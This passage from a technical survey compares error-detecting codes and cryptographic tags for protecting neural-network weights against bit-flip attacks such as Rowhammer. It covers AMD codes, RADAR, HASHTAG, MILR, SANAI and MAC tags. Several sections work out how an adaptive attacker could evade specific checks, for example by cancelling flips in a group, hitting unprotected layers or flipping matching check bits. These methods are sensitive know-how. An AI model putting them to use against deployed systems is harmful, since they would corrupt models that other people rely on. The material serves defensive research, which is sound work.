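Leaving out the highest power is just as dangerous. In 2006, Obana and Araki published a code with the check symbol s₁·x ⊕ … ⊕ s_d·x^d and a proof that it was secure. Cramer and colleagues found an attack that always succeeds. For three data symbols with s₃ not zero, the attacker adds b to x, s₃·b to s₂ and s₃·b² to s₁. The check symbol then changes by an amount that doesn't depend on x, so the attacker can calculate it. Obana and Araki independently found and fixed the mistake.

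### From one weight to a megabyte

With 64-bit symbols, d = 131,071 covers 1,048,568 weights of 8 bits each, eight bytes short of a mebibyte (MiB). The check misses any additive change with probability at most 131,072/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁷, or about one in 140 trillion. The random symbol and the check symbol together take up 128 bits.

The same formula gives these options for other block sizes:

| Data in one block | Symbol size | d | Extra bits | Extra storage | Largest chance of a miss |
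|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 8 bits | 1 | 16 | 200% | 1 in 128 |
| 8 bytes | 8 bits | 9 (one always zero) | 16 | 25% | 1 in 26 |
| 64 bytes | 32 bits | 17 (one always zero) | 64 | 12.5% | 1 in 239 million |
| 4,088 bytes | 64 bits | 511 | 128 | 0.4% | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| 1,048,568 bytes | 64 bits | 131,071 | 128 | 0.0015% | 2⁻⁴⁷ |

The 64-byte version uses the same proportion of check bits as the SEC-DED layout for server memory. Larger blocks save storage but take longer to check, as with the quadratic code.

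Cramer and colleagues also show that no code can do much better. To get δ down to 2^(−κ), a strong AMD code needs about 2κ extra bits. Each data string must have at least 2^κ codewords, because otherwise an attacker who knows the data could too easily guess the codeword c and add c ⊕ c′, which changes it into c′, a codeword for different data. The codewords for other data must also be rare enough that a random error seldom produces one, which takes another κ bits. A weak code must meet only the second requirement, so protection against an attacker who knows the weights takes about twice as many extra bits.

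For δ = 2⁻⁴⁷, any code must add at least 94 bits, and the polynomial code adds 128. No code could lower δ below one in 16 with only the eight check bits in an ordinary 72-bit memory word. For a megabyte of data and δ = 2⁻¹²⁸, the 2008 construction adds fewer than 300 bits, while the earlier code with x as long as the data adds nearly two megabytes.

A robust code can also be part of a strong code. Cramer and colleagues draw a random key, store it under a weak AMD code, and compute a check symbol from the data and the key. The weak code can protect the key because the key is random. This needs about 4κ extra bits. *On Strengthening of Weak Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes* (Alekseev, 2015) gives another method, and the resulting codes can also correct errors.

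The machine has to draw x itself when it loads the weights, because random bits that came with the model file would be as public as the weights. The machine can also draw a new x whenever it restores a block after an alarm, so the attacker learns nothing about the current x from failed attempts. With the MiB block, the probability that any of a million attempts would succeed is at most one in 140 million.

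### Masking the weights before the check

Hidden randomness can also make the weights look random before a robust code encodes them. Let z be a secret mask, drawn uniformly at random, with the same length as the data s. The machine computes y = s ⊕ z and stores y with a nonlinear check w(y), such as the quadratic one. Even if the attacker knows every bit of s, y is uniformly random, so all codewords are equally likely and the bound on Q(e) holds again.

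Masking a linear codeword did nothing for detection. To see the difference, suppose an attacker changes y by e, which changes the unmasked weights by e too. The check bits then have to change by

w(y ⊕ e) ⊕ w(y).

If w is linear, this equals w(e), which the attacker can calculate without knowing y. If w is nonlinear, the value also depends on y, which the mask hides.

For the weights 43 and 2 from the previous section, an attacker who flipped the top bit of the first weight without a mask in place always had to flip the check bits in the pattern 00011011 to avoid detection. With masks z₁ and z₂, the required pattern is 10000000·(2 ⊕ z₂). If z₂ is uniformly random, all 256 patterns are equally likely, so the attacker has one chance in 256 of choosing the right one.

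The order of masking and encoding matters. If the machine encodes the known weights and then masks the codeword, the mask cancels out before the check, and an attacker can still add c ⊕ c′. The scrambling that memory controllers apply after encoding therefore wouldn't help a robust code any more than it helps a linear one.

Each word also needs its own mask. If 13 words, each with eight check bits, share one mask, correctly guessing a single mask byte can be enough to change all 13. The chance of guessing that byte is one in 256.

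The machine needs z to recover the weights, so it has to store z. If z is in the same memory as y and the check covers only y, an attacker can change the recovered weight by flipping a bit of z, and y will still match its check bits.

The check can cover the mask too. Split y and z into r-bit symbols, multiply each symbol of y by the matching symbol of z and store the sum of the products. If an attacker changes yᵢ by a and zᵢ by b, the weight changes only if a ≠ b, and the masking equation for that symbol is

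(a ⊕ b)·zᵢ = a known value.

The equation has one solution, so the chance of a miss is 2⁻ʳ, and changing other symbols too doesn't raise it. The mask must be as large as the model, whereas the polynomial code needs only 128 random and check bits per block. A machine could instead generate the mask from a short secret seed in the processor, but the guarantee would then depend on that seed much as a keyed tag depends on its key.

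### If the attacker can read some of the hidden bits

An attacker who can read x can calculate the right check symbol for any altered weights. A rootkit or malicious peripheral with access to the whole memory can therefore defeat the polynomial code every time.

Cramer and colleagues point out that only x and the check symbol have to be kept private, so the weights can stay in readable memory. Hiding x alone isn't enough, because someone who knows the weights and reads the check symbol can set f(x, s) equal to it and solve for x. The equation has at most d + 2 solutions, so with one weight per block at most three values of x remain. With 1 MiB blocks, a model with eight billion 8-bit weights has about 7,600 pairs of x and check symbol, which take up 122 kilobytes and could fit in memory on the processor chip.

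A Rowhammer attacker can't read the hidden bits directly but may learn some of them, since the odds of a flip can depend on the data around a weak cell. Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini (2013), in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation in the Presence of Leakage*, introduced leakage-resilient AMD codes for attackers with partial knowledge. If a fraction α of the random symbol leaks, the bound for the polynomial code rises from (d + 1)/q to

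(d + 1)/q^(1−α).

Each leaked bit doubles the bound on the attacker's chance of success. For the MiB block, the bound is 2⁻³¹ after 16 of the 64 random bits have leaked and 2⁻¹⁵ after 32. After 47, it reaches one and no longer limits the attacker's chance. Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini found that AMD codes with the best known efficiency are also optimal under this kind of leakage.

They found it harder to protect data that come in blocks, where the attacker may know everything except part of one block. They designed a new code for this case because existing ones work poorly. The new code is deterministic and relies on the attacker's uncertainty about the data, so it can't protect published weights.

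An attacker who can choose which part of the memory to read is a much bigger problem. *Detecting Algebraic Manipulation in Leaky Storage Systems* (Lin, Safavi-Naini and Wang, 2016) models an attacker who learns a fraction ρ of the information in the codeword. All the randomness of the polynomial code is in one of its d + 2 symbols, so the code tolerates only ρ < 1/(d + 2). In the MiB block, an attacker who could read any 64 bits they chose would read x.

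Lin, Safavi-Naini and Wang prove that a strong code for this setting can use at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the memory for data, where ρ is the fraction the attacker can read. For example, if the attacker can read any tenth of the memory, at least a tenth must be hidden randomness, because the attacker could otherwise read all the random bits.

They also give a construction that reaches this limit for an attacker who reads chosen symbols and then picks an error. It encodes the data with the polynomial code, then mixes the resulting codeword linearly with extra random symbols so that any fraction ρ of the stored symbols is independent of that codeword. Because the mixing is linear, any error the attacker adds to memory becomes an error added to the AMD codeword, and the original bound applies.

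Protecting the MiB block against someone who can read any 10% of it takes about 14,600 extra random symbols, or 11% more memory. Memory also no longer holds the weights in plain form, so the machine has to undo the mixing before it can use them. That would take a lot of extra computation for a model that reads billions of weights for every token.

### If the attacker can overwrite

An attacker who can overwrite a whole block doesn't need to know x. They can choose new weights s′ and a random symbol x′, calculate f(x′, s′), and write all three to memory. The decoder accepts the block because it is a valid codeword. It can check only the current contents of the memory, which an honest encoder could also have written.

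An attacker can defeat the polynomial code by clearing the hidden bits. If x and the check symbol (16 bytes in total) are both zero, the check passes for any weights, because every term of f contains x. The attacker can then change the rest of the block freely. The decoder could reject x = 0, which would catch blank memory, but an attacker who can write other values would choose a different x.

This limit applies to every code. Jafargholi and Wichs proved in 2015 that codes can detect tampering from very large families of functions, where each function maps the old memory contents to new ones. *Towards Universal Quantum Tamper Detection* extends the result to quantum systems. The classical result limits the size of the family and places two conditions on each function. The function must change almost every string, since unchanged contents leave nothing to detect. Its output must also be unpredictable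 when the input is random, which rules out writing a fixed codeword. XORing a nonzero pattern onto the memory satisfies both conditions, because it changes every string and the result is as random as the original.

Non-malleable codes, a weaker alternative, ensure that tampering produces either the original data or something unrelated to it. That can protect a secret key, because a device with an unrelated key reveals nothing about the real one. But it doesn't protect a public model, since an attacker who replaces the weights with entirely different ones has succeeded.

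The guarantee depends on whether the attacker can overwrite the hidden bits. For an attacker who already knows the weights, overwriting the weights has no advantage over adding an error to them. If x and the check symbol are on the processor chip and the attacker can't reach them, the polynomial code's bound still holds against someone who can read and write all of main memory.

Cramer and colleagues also describe a variant in which only the random bits are private. The machine adds a second random symbol to the check symbol before storing it, and keeps both random symbols hidden. The attacker can read and overwrite the weights and the check symbol, and can add errors to the hidden symbols, but the chance that the tampering goes undetected stays within the original bound. Each hidden pair can protect only one version of one block.

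Rowhammer isn't purely additive, because each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. In the hidden bits, the resulting error therefore depends on values that the attacker doesn't know, so the proof no longer applies as it stands. The loss is easy to limit, though. If an attacker targets j hidden bits, at most 2ʲ different error patterns can result, and each goes unnoticed for at most d + 1 values of x. The total chance is therefore at most

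2ʲ·(d + 1)/q.

An attacker who targets five of the 128 hidden bits raises the bound for the MiB block from 2⁻⁴⁷ to 2⁻⁴², which hardly matters. Clearing or setting all 128 would defeat the check, but even on the A6000 an attacker has practically no chance of finding weak cells in all of those positions. The bound doesn't help against a Rowhammer attacker who first takes over the page tables.

### Memory designs

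AMD codes only detect errors, but a computer's main memory also has to keep working despite single-bit faults. In *Reliable and secure memories based on algebraic manipulation correction codes*, Wang and Karpovsky (2012) propose a memory architecture whose codes can correct errors and also guarantee a certain detection probability against any error pattern. In *Design of Strongly Secure Communication and Computation Channels*, Karpovsky and Wang (2014) argue that traditional codes are safe only if attackers don't know the data or can't control the errors, and they design codes for attackers who know the data and can control the errors.

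Ge built hardware versions of strongly secure SEC-DED memories for cryptographic devices in *Design of reliable and secure devices by algebraic manipulation codes* (2012). Ge compared them with earlier SEC-DED designs on the number of undetected errors, kernel size, the chance of a wrong correction, and circuit speed, area and power. The design also includes a procedure for telling random errors from attacks. Without it, a memory that repairs single-bit faults would help an attacker test weak cells one at a time.

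The same thesis tested AMD codes on multipliers. Ge injected faults at the outputs of logic gates inside the protected circuits, and the check missed no more of them than the theory predicted. This result is encouraging, but the overhead of protecting memory for billions of weights differs from that of protecting a multiplier in a cipher chip.

The calculation itself is simple. Horner's rule evaluates the polynomial from the inside out:

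f(x, s) = x·(s₁ ⊕ x·(s₂ ⊕ … x·(s_d ⊕ x²)…)).

This takes d + 1 multiplications, including the one for x². A 64-byte block with 32-bit symbols needs 18, compared with eight for the quadratic code. The quadratic code's eight products are independent, so a chip can compute them in parallel, while each step of Horner's rule needs the result of the previous one. Karpovsky and Wang use a version of the rule with several random variables to save multipliers.

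Software can store model weights as AMD codewords in ordinary ECC memory, without a special memory chip. The hardware still repairs accidental flips, and the AMD check is there to catch errors that get past it. Wrong repairs by the hardware don't weaken the AMD guarantee, because a linear decoder chooses its repair from the syndrome, which depends only on the error pattern. The flips and the wrong repair therefore add up to another additive error that doesn't depend on x. The three-flip error that an A6000 silently turned into a four-flip one would have had at most one chance in 140 trillion of passing the check on a 1 MiB block.

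## How have codes and checksums performed on real networks?

In published tests, codes and checksums have caught nearly all the bit flips that standard attacks make in a model's weights. There is much less evidence about attackers who design their attacks to evade the check. Nobody appears to have published a test of a robust nonlinear code or an AMD code on network weights. Hardware tests of robust codes, such as the one by Tomashevich and colleagues, have used cipher circuits.

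Engineers have used short checksums, hashes and linear codes on neural networks. They have kept the overhead low by concentrating on the bits and layers that known attacks target, which works as long as attackers keep targeting them.

### Two check bits for every 512 weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) began *RADAR* by studying which bits an attack picks. They ran the 2019 bit-flip search 100 times on each of two image classifiers, flipping ten bits each time. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20, a small network, hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of the targeted weights were small, and flipping the top bit made them large.

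Their scheme therefore concentrates on top bits. It divides each layer into groups of weights, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the total M:

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2
S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

A top-bit flip raises or lowers M by 128, so S_B always reverses. If two top bits in a group flip, S_B returns to its old value. S_A still detects the pair if both flips change M in the same direction, because M then changes by 256. If they change M in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the check misses both flips.

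An attacker who knows the weights could easily choose an opposite pair, so RADAR adds two secrets. A 16-bit key for each layer determines which weights the chip subtracts instead of adding. Each group also combines weights from widely separated places in the layer, and the designer can keep the spacing secret. Without the key, an attacker can't tell whether two changes will cancel. If the key bits are random and independent, any even number of top-bit flips in one group goes undetected half the time.

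Li and colleagues tested this on a layer of 512 weights in a million trials, each flipping the top bits of ten randomly chosen weights. With groups of 16 weights, the check missed about one attack in a million. This is close to the expected rate, because an attack goes undetected only if every affected group receives an even number of flips, and each of those groups then passes the check with probability one half.

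The short key is a weakness, though. A group can hold 512 weights, so the chip has to reuse the 16 key bits, presumably by repeating them in order. Two weights 16 places apart in a group would then share a key bit, and an attacker who worked out the spacing could flip an opposite pair in those two weights without any risk of detection.

The chip keeps the reference bits in its own memory, which Li and colleagues assume Rowhammer can't reach. It recomputes the bits whenever it loads weights from main memory. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512 weights, the reference bits took up 5.6 kilobytes, and the check added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated processor. A 13-bit CRC for each group needed 36.4 kilobytes and took about five times as long to compute.

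RADAR detected about 96% of the bit flips in ResNet-18. Most of the flips it missed were probably in lower bits, because flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which moves it past a multiple of 128 only half the time. In the first study, 8.7% of the flips hit lower bits. If RADAR missed half of those, its detection rate would be almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured. An operator who needs only one alarm per attack would have noticed nearly all of these attacks.

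Detecting individual flips matters more for the repair, in which the chip sets every weight in a suspicious group to zero. After ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, zeroing the suspicious groups restored it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, but the detailed results don't support that figure. Loading a clean copy of the weights takes longer but loses no accuracy.

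Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the checksum but not its secrets. This attacker made ten extra flips in ResNet-20 to cancel the original ten in the checksum. The attack often worked when each group was a run of neighbouring weights, but spreading each group's weights out kept detection near its usual level. An attacker who avoids the top bits needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage, and keeping a third bit of the total makes those flips detectable too.

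Velčický and colleagues object that an attacker who can also change the reference bits could defeat RADAR with one additional fault. The objection is fair for a device that keeps those bits in ordinary memory, but RADAR's design avoids storing them there.

### Checking only the sensitive layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reduces overhead in another way. It measures which layers are most vulnerable to bit flips, hashes their weights before deployment and compares fresh hashes with the originals while the model runs. Velčický and colleagues report that HASHTAG achieved 100% detection on ResNet-18 with 0.01% extra computation and 1.8 kilobytes of memory. *AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) adds a circuit for reconfigurable chips that computes the hashes in parallel with the network.

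HASHTAG has a provable bound on detection, based on a hash function that seldom gives two inputs the same output. The low collision rate limits how often a random change goes unnoticed, but it doesn't stop an attacker from computing the hash and finding a change that preserves it, unless finding one is infeasible or the hash depends on a secret. An attacker with the weights can also repeat the sensitivity analysis, which needs only the model, and attack the most damaging layer that isn't hashed.

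NeuroPots, which Velčický and colleagues also describe, checks even fewer weights. It plants "honey weights" that look like attractive targets and checks mainly those. The memory overhead is at most 1.3%, but the protection depends on the attacker targeting the honey weights.

### Checking what a layer computes

A defender can also check the weights indirectly, by running a layer on a known input and comparing the output with a stored one. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) generates the test input from a stored seed and keeps the correct outputs on a disk or in another memory less exposed than DRAM.

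In a fully connected layer, each output is the product of an input vector a and a column of weights b. One stored number c = a·b can therefore check a whole column. If tampering changes the column by δ, the output changes by a·δ, and the check misses the tampering only if

a·δ = 0.

Altering a single weight changes the output unless the matching input is zero or rounding removes the difference. Changes δ₁ and δ₂ to two weights can cancel if a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ = 0, where a₁ and a₂ are the matching inputs. An attacker who knows the seed used to generate the inputs can choose changes that cancel. An attacker who doesn't know the seed has to guess the ratio of a₁ to a₂, so the seed works much like a key.

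With enough known inputs and outputs, software can also solve the same equations for the weights and restore a whole layer, however many are wrong. Ponader and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers by flipping random bits, inverting all the bits of random weights and overwriting whole layers with random values. None of these tests included an attacker who tried to change the weights while still satisfying the equations. The check also runs on a schedule, so a tampered model can give wrong answers until the next check.

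*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the weights satisfy linear rules, so that the machine can check ordinary outputs as it computes them. In the paper's main example, the last row of a layer's weight matrix is minus the sum of the other 255 rows. The layer's 256 outputs must then add up to zero for every input, and any other total reveals an error. The weights take up no more memory, because the rules only restrict which values they can have.

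Lu and colleagues point out that errors satisfying such rules have measure zero, so a random error of arbitrary size has no chance of satisfying them. An attacker, however, can satisfy this rule by adding a number to one weight and subtracting it from another in the same column. Lu and colleagues impose further rules, but their algorithm uses these only to repair errors that the first check has already found. They tested random errors in one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but did not test any attacks.

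### More flips for every change

DeepNcode makes weights harder to change instead of detecting changes. It can require seven bit flips to turn the 4-bit weight 5 into −3. This is possible with the seven-bit Hamming code from the first section because its 16 codewords form eight pairs whose members differ in all seven bits. An ordinary encoder gives 5 and −3 codewords that differ in only three bits, but the designer can instead assign paired codewords to weights that differ only in their top bit, as 5 and −3 do.

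In this seven-bit code, each codeword has only one opposite, which differs from it in all seven bits, the maximum possible. Changing a codeword into any of the others takes three or four flips, so the designer has to decide which changes are the most dangerous.

Velčický and colleagues tested ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on small photographs with three published attacks, one of them designed to change the answer for a particular input. The number of bit flips needed rose by an average of 6.6 to 7.6 times for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times for 8-bit weights, while the method used 50% to 125% more memory. The method has no key, but the decoding program has to stay intact. They argue that it usually does, because small devices keep programs in flash memory, which is safe from Rowhammer.

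### Check bits hidden in the weights

Other schemes store the check bits inside the weights, so the model needs no extra memory. Ponader and colleagues describe one that uses one bit from each of eight 8-bit weights, which provides eight check bits for the 64-bit word. Lu and colleagues note that others use spare bits or the less significant bits of each weight.

Most of these embedded codes target random faults. Rahaman and colleagues compared their own scheme, SANAI, with five others at an error rate of 6%, with the errors arriving in bursts. The figures are the share of its original accuracy that a model kept, averaged over eight combinations of model and image collection:

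| Scheme | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 1% |
| Opportunistic parity | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 94% |
| SANAI | 97% |

The figures for the other schemes come from the E3-CODE paper, which used less accurate versions of the same models, so the small gap between the last two rows means little. According to Rahaman and colleagues, the earlier schemes treat every layer alike, and anyone with the weights can read their check bits.

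SANAI uses a BCH code, a linear code that can correct several errors in one codeword. It finds fragile layers by flipping random bits in one layer at a time or, for language models, by using the slope of the model's error. It then protects the top few bits of each weight in the most fragile layers. In the version for language models, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all. The software stores 88 check bits for each codeword, and the decoder can repair up to 12 wrong bits.

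The scheme stores these check bits in the low bits of weights in less sensitive layers, which Rahaman and colleagues call carriers. By default, a carrier weight can hold five hidden bits out of its eight, which can change its value by up to 16 steps. The check bits therefore take up no extra memory, but they make the carrier weights less precise. Rahaman and colleagues report that the image classifiers lost no measurable accuracy on small photographs, but they found that 4-bit models don't have enough room for the check bits.

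SANAI uses a secret key to scramble the hidden check bits and to determine which weights share a codeword. The second use turned out to be important because the 2019 attack concentrates its flips in a few early layers.

### SANAI under attack

Rahaman and colleagues tested a lighter code, which covers 24 weights per codeword and can repair four errors in each, by flipping the same 500 bits in ResNet-18 under two layouts. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords had more errors than the decoder could repair, with up to 14 in one, and accuracy at sorting small photographs into ten classes fell to 10.1%. When the key spread neighbouring weights across different codewords, no codeword had more than three errors and accuracy was 94.9%, almost the same as before the attack.

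The same method restored ResNet-50's accuracy to 94.8%. Compact networks did worse, even with the stronger code. MobileNet-V2 recovered to only 64.1%, and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3%, the level of random guessing. SANAI cut the success rate of the targeted attack T-BFA from more than 90% to between 0% and 8%.

The language-model tests used the strong code. AttentionBreaker reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0% with ten flips. SANAI repaired all ten, which restored the original score, and also repaired SilentStriker's 160 flips. A separate test on Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model, used between one and 100 sign flips, with 20 trials for each number of flips tested. The decoder found and repaired every flip in every trial. It raised no false alarms on about 12 million clean codewords.

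In the most extreme test, an attacker flipped 1.17 million sign bits in the 8-billion-weight model, but this had no effect because each codeword covers 12 weights, and so contains only 12 sign bits, and the decoder can repair 12 errors per codeword. Flipping sign bits alone can therefore never exceed what the decoder can repair, even if the attacker knows the layout.

To get past the decoder, an attacker has to flip a second bit in at least one of the 12 weights. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B by putting 13 errors into each codeword they targeted. The table gives the model's perplexity after SANAI had tried to repair it, starting from 17.65 for the undamaged model:

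| Chosen errors | Layout public | Layout secret | Attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without the key to the secret layout, the attacker's errors scattered across many codewords and the decoder repaired them all. Rahaman and colleagues say that an attacker who has the key does less damage per error than one attacking a public layout, and they cite the results for 650 errors. But at four of the six attack sizes, the attacker with the key did more damage. On Llama-3.2-1B, this happened at every attack size tested under both layouts. After 1,300 errors, perplexity was 48.7 when the attacker had the key and 23.0 under the public layout. The secret layout therefore doesn't reliably reduce damage once an attacker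 has the key.

Even when the attacker had the key, the decoder detected errors in every attack. A code that can repair any 12 errors has a minimum distance of at least 25, so a system that only raised an alarm, without repairing errors, would detect any pattern of up to 24 flips in a codeword. An attacker with the key could also evade this detection by changing the hidden check bits to match, but Rahaman and colleagues didn't test this.

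### The weights that SANAI doesn't protect

SANAI's main results assume that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the carriers intact. Random errors in the carriers lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only modestly. With 12% of bits flipped in the protected layers, accuracy stayed at 93.1% when the carriers were intact and fell to 89.3% when they had errors at the same rate. An unprotected model did no better than guessing. Language models were more sensitive. In one set of runs, some of the check bits had to be stored in the layers that received the errors, and a 6% error rate reduced Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 77.9% to 51.9%.

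Besides damaging the check bits, an attacker can flip the sign of a carrier weight and leave every codeword valid, because the code doesn't cover the carriers' top bits. In the tests, the code protected between 10% and 60% of a model's weights.

When a code protects only part of a network, flips in the rest can still sharply reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the code protected 10% of ResNet-18 and repaired every error in that part at each attack size tested. Accuracy still fell from 76.1% to 75.4% after 100 flips, 50.6% after 250 and 1.5% after 500, because some of the flips landed in the unprotected 90%. When the code covered 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the layer that AttentionBreaker targets was just outside the protected part. Ten sign flips then reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to 27.0%, as if it had no protection. With 30% coverage, the code protected that layer and the model recovered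 completely.

In both cases the attack hit unprotected weights by chance. But SANAI's ranking of layers depends only on the model, so an attacker can also compute it and work out which layers SANAI protects. The attacker could then look for the most damaging flips in the remaining layers. Rahaman and colleagues didn't try this. In their attack with 1.17 million flips, they tested every candidate weight in one layer, which the code protected. They neither protected nor attacked the matrices at a language model's input and output.

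### A hardware check with masked check bits

Rahaman and colleagues also built a checker for an AI accelerator. The checker raises an alarm, and software handles any repairs. It checks 16 weights at a time, in the order the chip reads them. Together, the top seven bits of each weight make up 112 data bits, and 14 check bits replace the lowest bit in 14 of the weights. The chip XORs the check bits with a keystream it generates from a secret seed.

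In a simulation that flipped each of the eight bit positions once in each of 8,774 blocks, the checker flagged all 70,192 faults. It raised no false alarms when the network classified 100 images. The checker added 0.41% to the chip's logic area and caused no delay. A version that corrected errors in hardware made a wrong repair in 47% of blocks with three flipped bits, so the designers decided against it.

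The code's minimum distance is five, so the checker also detects any two, three or four flips in a block, even if an attacker chooses them. Rahaman and colleagues note that five or more flips can escape detection if they form a codeword, but they didn't measure how easily an attacker could choose such flips. That can be inferred from the code's definition, but nobody has reported such an attack on the chip.

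The code is linear, so every codeword is also an error pattern that it can't detect. There are 15,372 codewords with five flips, and each of the 126 bits in a block belongs to 610 of them. An attacker who wants to flip a particular sign bit can therefore choose among 610 sets of four other flips that hide it. They can also leave all the other data bits alone and flip only the check bits that must change to match. Each check bit is the lowest bit of a weight, so each extra flip moves a weight by one step.

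Masking the check bits makes no difference, for the same reason that encrypting the CRC didn't protect WEP. The attacker flips the check bits that match the change to the data, and the mask cancels out on the next read. An attacker who can flip individual bits, or read a block before writing it, therefore doesn't need the seed. Rahaman and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't forge the check bits without the seed holds only for someone who has to write them from scratch. They also note that the keystream is predictable after about 40 bits and suggest a small block cipher as a replacement, which would make the mask unpredictable but wouldn't stop this attack.

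SANAI's software code is harder to attack this way because the attacker doesn't know which check bits belong to which weight. A checker that reads weights in order can't use a scattered layout, so the attacker knows which weights are in each block.

A Rowhammer attacker would still have great difficulty. If one cell in 75,000 is weak, as on the A6000, and the weak cells are scattered independently, the chance is less than one in a trillion that a gigabyte of weights contains a block where all five cells of such a pattern are weak. But Rahaman and colleagues also want the checker to stop compromised software that can write to the weights, and such software can flip any five bits.

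The same 14 bits could protect the weights better with the polynomial AMD code over 14-bit symbols. The 112 data bits make eight symbols, and a ninth that is always zero brings the number of data symbols, d, to 9. A chosen change would then go undetected with probability at most 10/16,384, or about one in 1,600. This bound requires that the chip derive the random symbol and a mask for the check symbol from its seed, separately for each block, and that an attacker can't predict either. The circuit would need multipliers for a 14-bit field, and its size is unknown.

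Rahaman and colleagues' second design shows how much detection depends on small choices. It adds up 16 weights with secret signs, divides the total by 64, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores whether the result is odd. The checker detected every flip of the second-highest bit, half of the flips one bit lower and none of the sign flips. A sign flip changes the total by 128, or two steps of 64, so the stored bit stays the same. RADAR uses almost the same calculation with steps of 128 and detects any single sign flip.

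### Comparison

The comparison below includes the polynomial AMD code from the previous section, although it has no test results on networks:

| Scheme | What it guarantees | What must stay secret or out of reach | What the tests tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | detects an odd number of top-bit flips in a group, and an even number about half the time | key, spacing and reference bits | chosen flips, including an attacker who knew about the checksum |
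| HASHTAG, AccHashtag | detects changes in the hashed layers, except hash collisions | reference hashes | chosen flips |
| MILR | detects one changed weight per column if the output changes enough | seed and stored outputs | random flips and random overwriting |
| Real-number code | detects almost all random errors | the linear rules | random errors |
| DeepNcode | requires a minimum number of flips for each change | decoding program | chosen flips |
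| E3-CODE and similar codes | correct a few errors per codeword | nothing secret | random bursts |
| SANAI, software | repairs up to four or 12 errors per codeword in protected layers | key, and carriers with few errors | chosen flips in protected layers, with and without the key |
| SANAI, hardware | detects up to four flips per block | seed, though hiding it doesn't stop chosen patterns | single flips |
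| Polynomial AMD code | misses any additive change to a 1 MiB block with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁷ | random symbol and check symbol | nothing on weights |

Most tests with deliberately chosen bit flips used attacks designed for unprotected models. Only Li and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues report attackers who adapted to the check, and those attackers still aimed mainly at the bits the defence covered.

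The tested schemes have no storage advantage over an AMD code. ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights would take up 12 blocks of 1 MiB, which would need 192 bytes of random and check bits in total, compared with 5.6 kilobytes for RADAR. The AMD code's computing time is still an open question. A full check of the model would take about 1.5 million multiplications of 64-bit symbols, and each multiplication takes much more work than one of RADAR's additions.

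A miss rate of 2⁻⁴⁷ is too low to confirm with any feasible number of trials, so the evidence for it has to come from the proof. Experiments could still measure how fast the check runs on a real accelerator and reveal mistakes in the implementation.

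## When is a keyed cryptographic tag the better check, and what does it cost?

A keyed tag is the better check when an attacker can read or overwrite the memory, because its security depends on one secret that never leaves the processor. Storing tags for model weights can take as little as 0.2% more memory. Computing them is the larger overhead, since checking every read means verifying data as fast as the memory delivers it.

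The tag comes from a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns data and a secret key into a short string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the tag for new data, even after seeing many valid tags for other data.

### How a tag protects a block of weights

1. The processor draws a random key K and keeps it on the chip.
2. It checks the publisher's signature on the model file and divides the weights into blocks, say of 4 KiB.
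3. For the block B at address a in model version v, it computes the tag t = MAC_K(B, a, v) and writes t to main memory.
4. Each time it reads the block, it recomputes the tag and raises an alarm if the result differs from t.

Suppose an attacker knows all the weights, has read every block and tag, and can write anything to main memory. To turn a weight of 43 into −85, the attacker overwrites B with an altered block B′ and then needs the tag MAC_K(B′, a, v). The old tag was computed for B, and no tag in memory was computed for B′. Copying a valid block and its tag from another address also fails, because the processor supplies the address itself and computes a different tag.

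The attacker can then only guess the tag, and a million guesses at a 64-bit tag succeed with a probability of about one in 18 trillion. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a memory-protection design for accelerators, uses such a tag over data, address and version to stop attackers from substituting, moving or replaying blocks.

A keyed tag is secure only if software can't read the key and the machine doesn't compute tags for the attacker's changes. Some designs compute a new tag for every write through the memory controller, so a rootkit that changes the weights with ordinary writes would get a valid tag. Since weights don't change in use, the machine can stop issuing tags for them once it has loaded the model. In *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a design for language-model accelerators, trusted software computes the weights' tags before deployment.

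The machine must also limit failed attempts and hold back results until the check is complete. The design by Qi and colleagues locks a key after 64 failures and lets nothing leave the chip until the tag has matched. Without that delay, a program could use corrupted weights before the alarm stops it, as happened on the NVIDIA card whose driver took ten milliseconds to react.

### A plain hash with a protected reference

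A machine can also check for tampering without a key by computing an ordinary cryptographic hash of each block at load time, storing the hashes where the attacker can't write, and comparing them with fresh hashes later. Even an attacker who knows the hash function and all the stored hashes has to find a different block with the same hash to escape detection, which is infeasible if the hash function is good.

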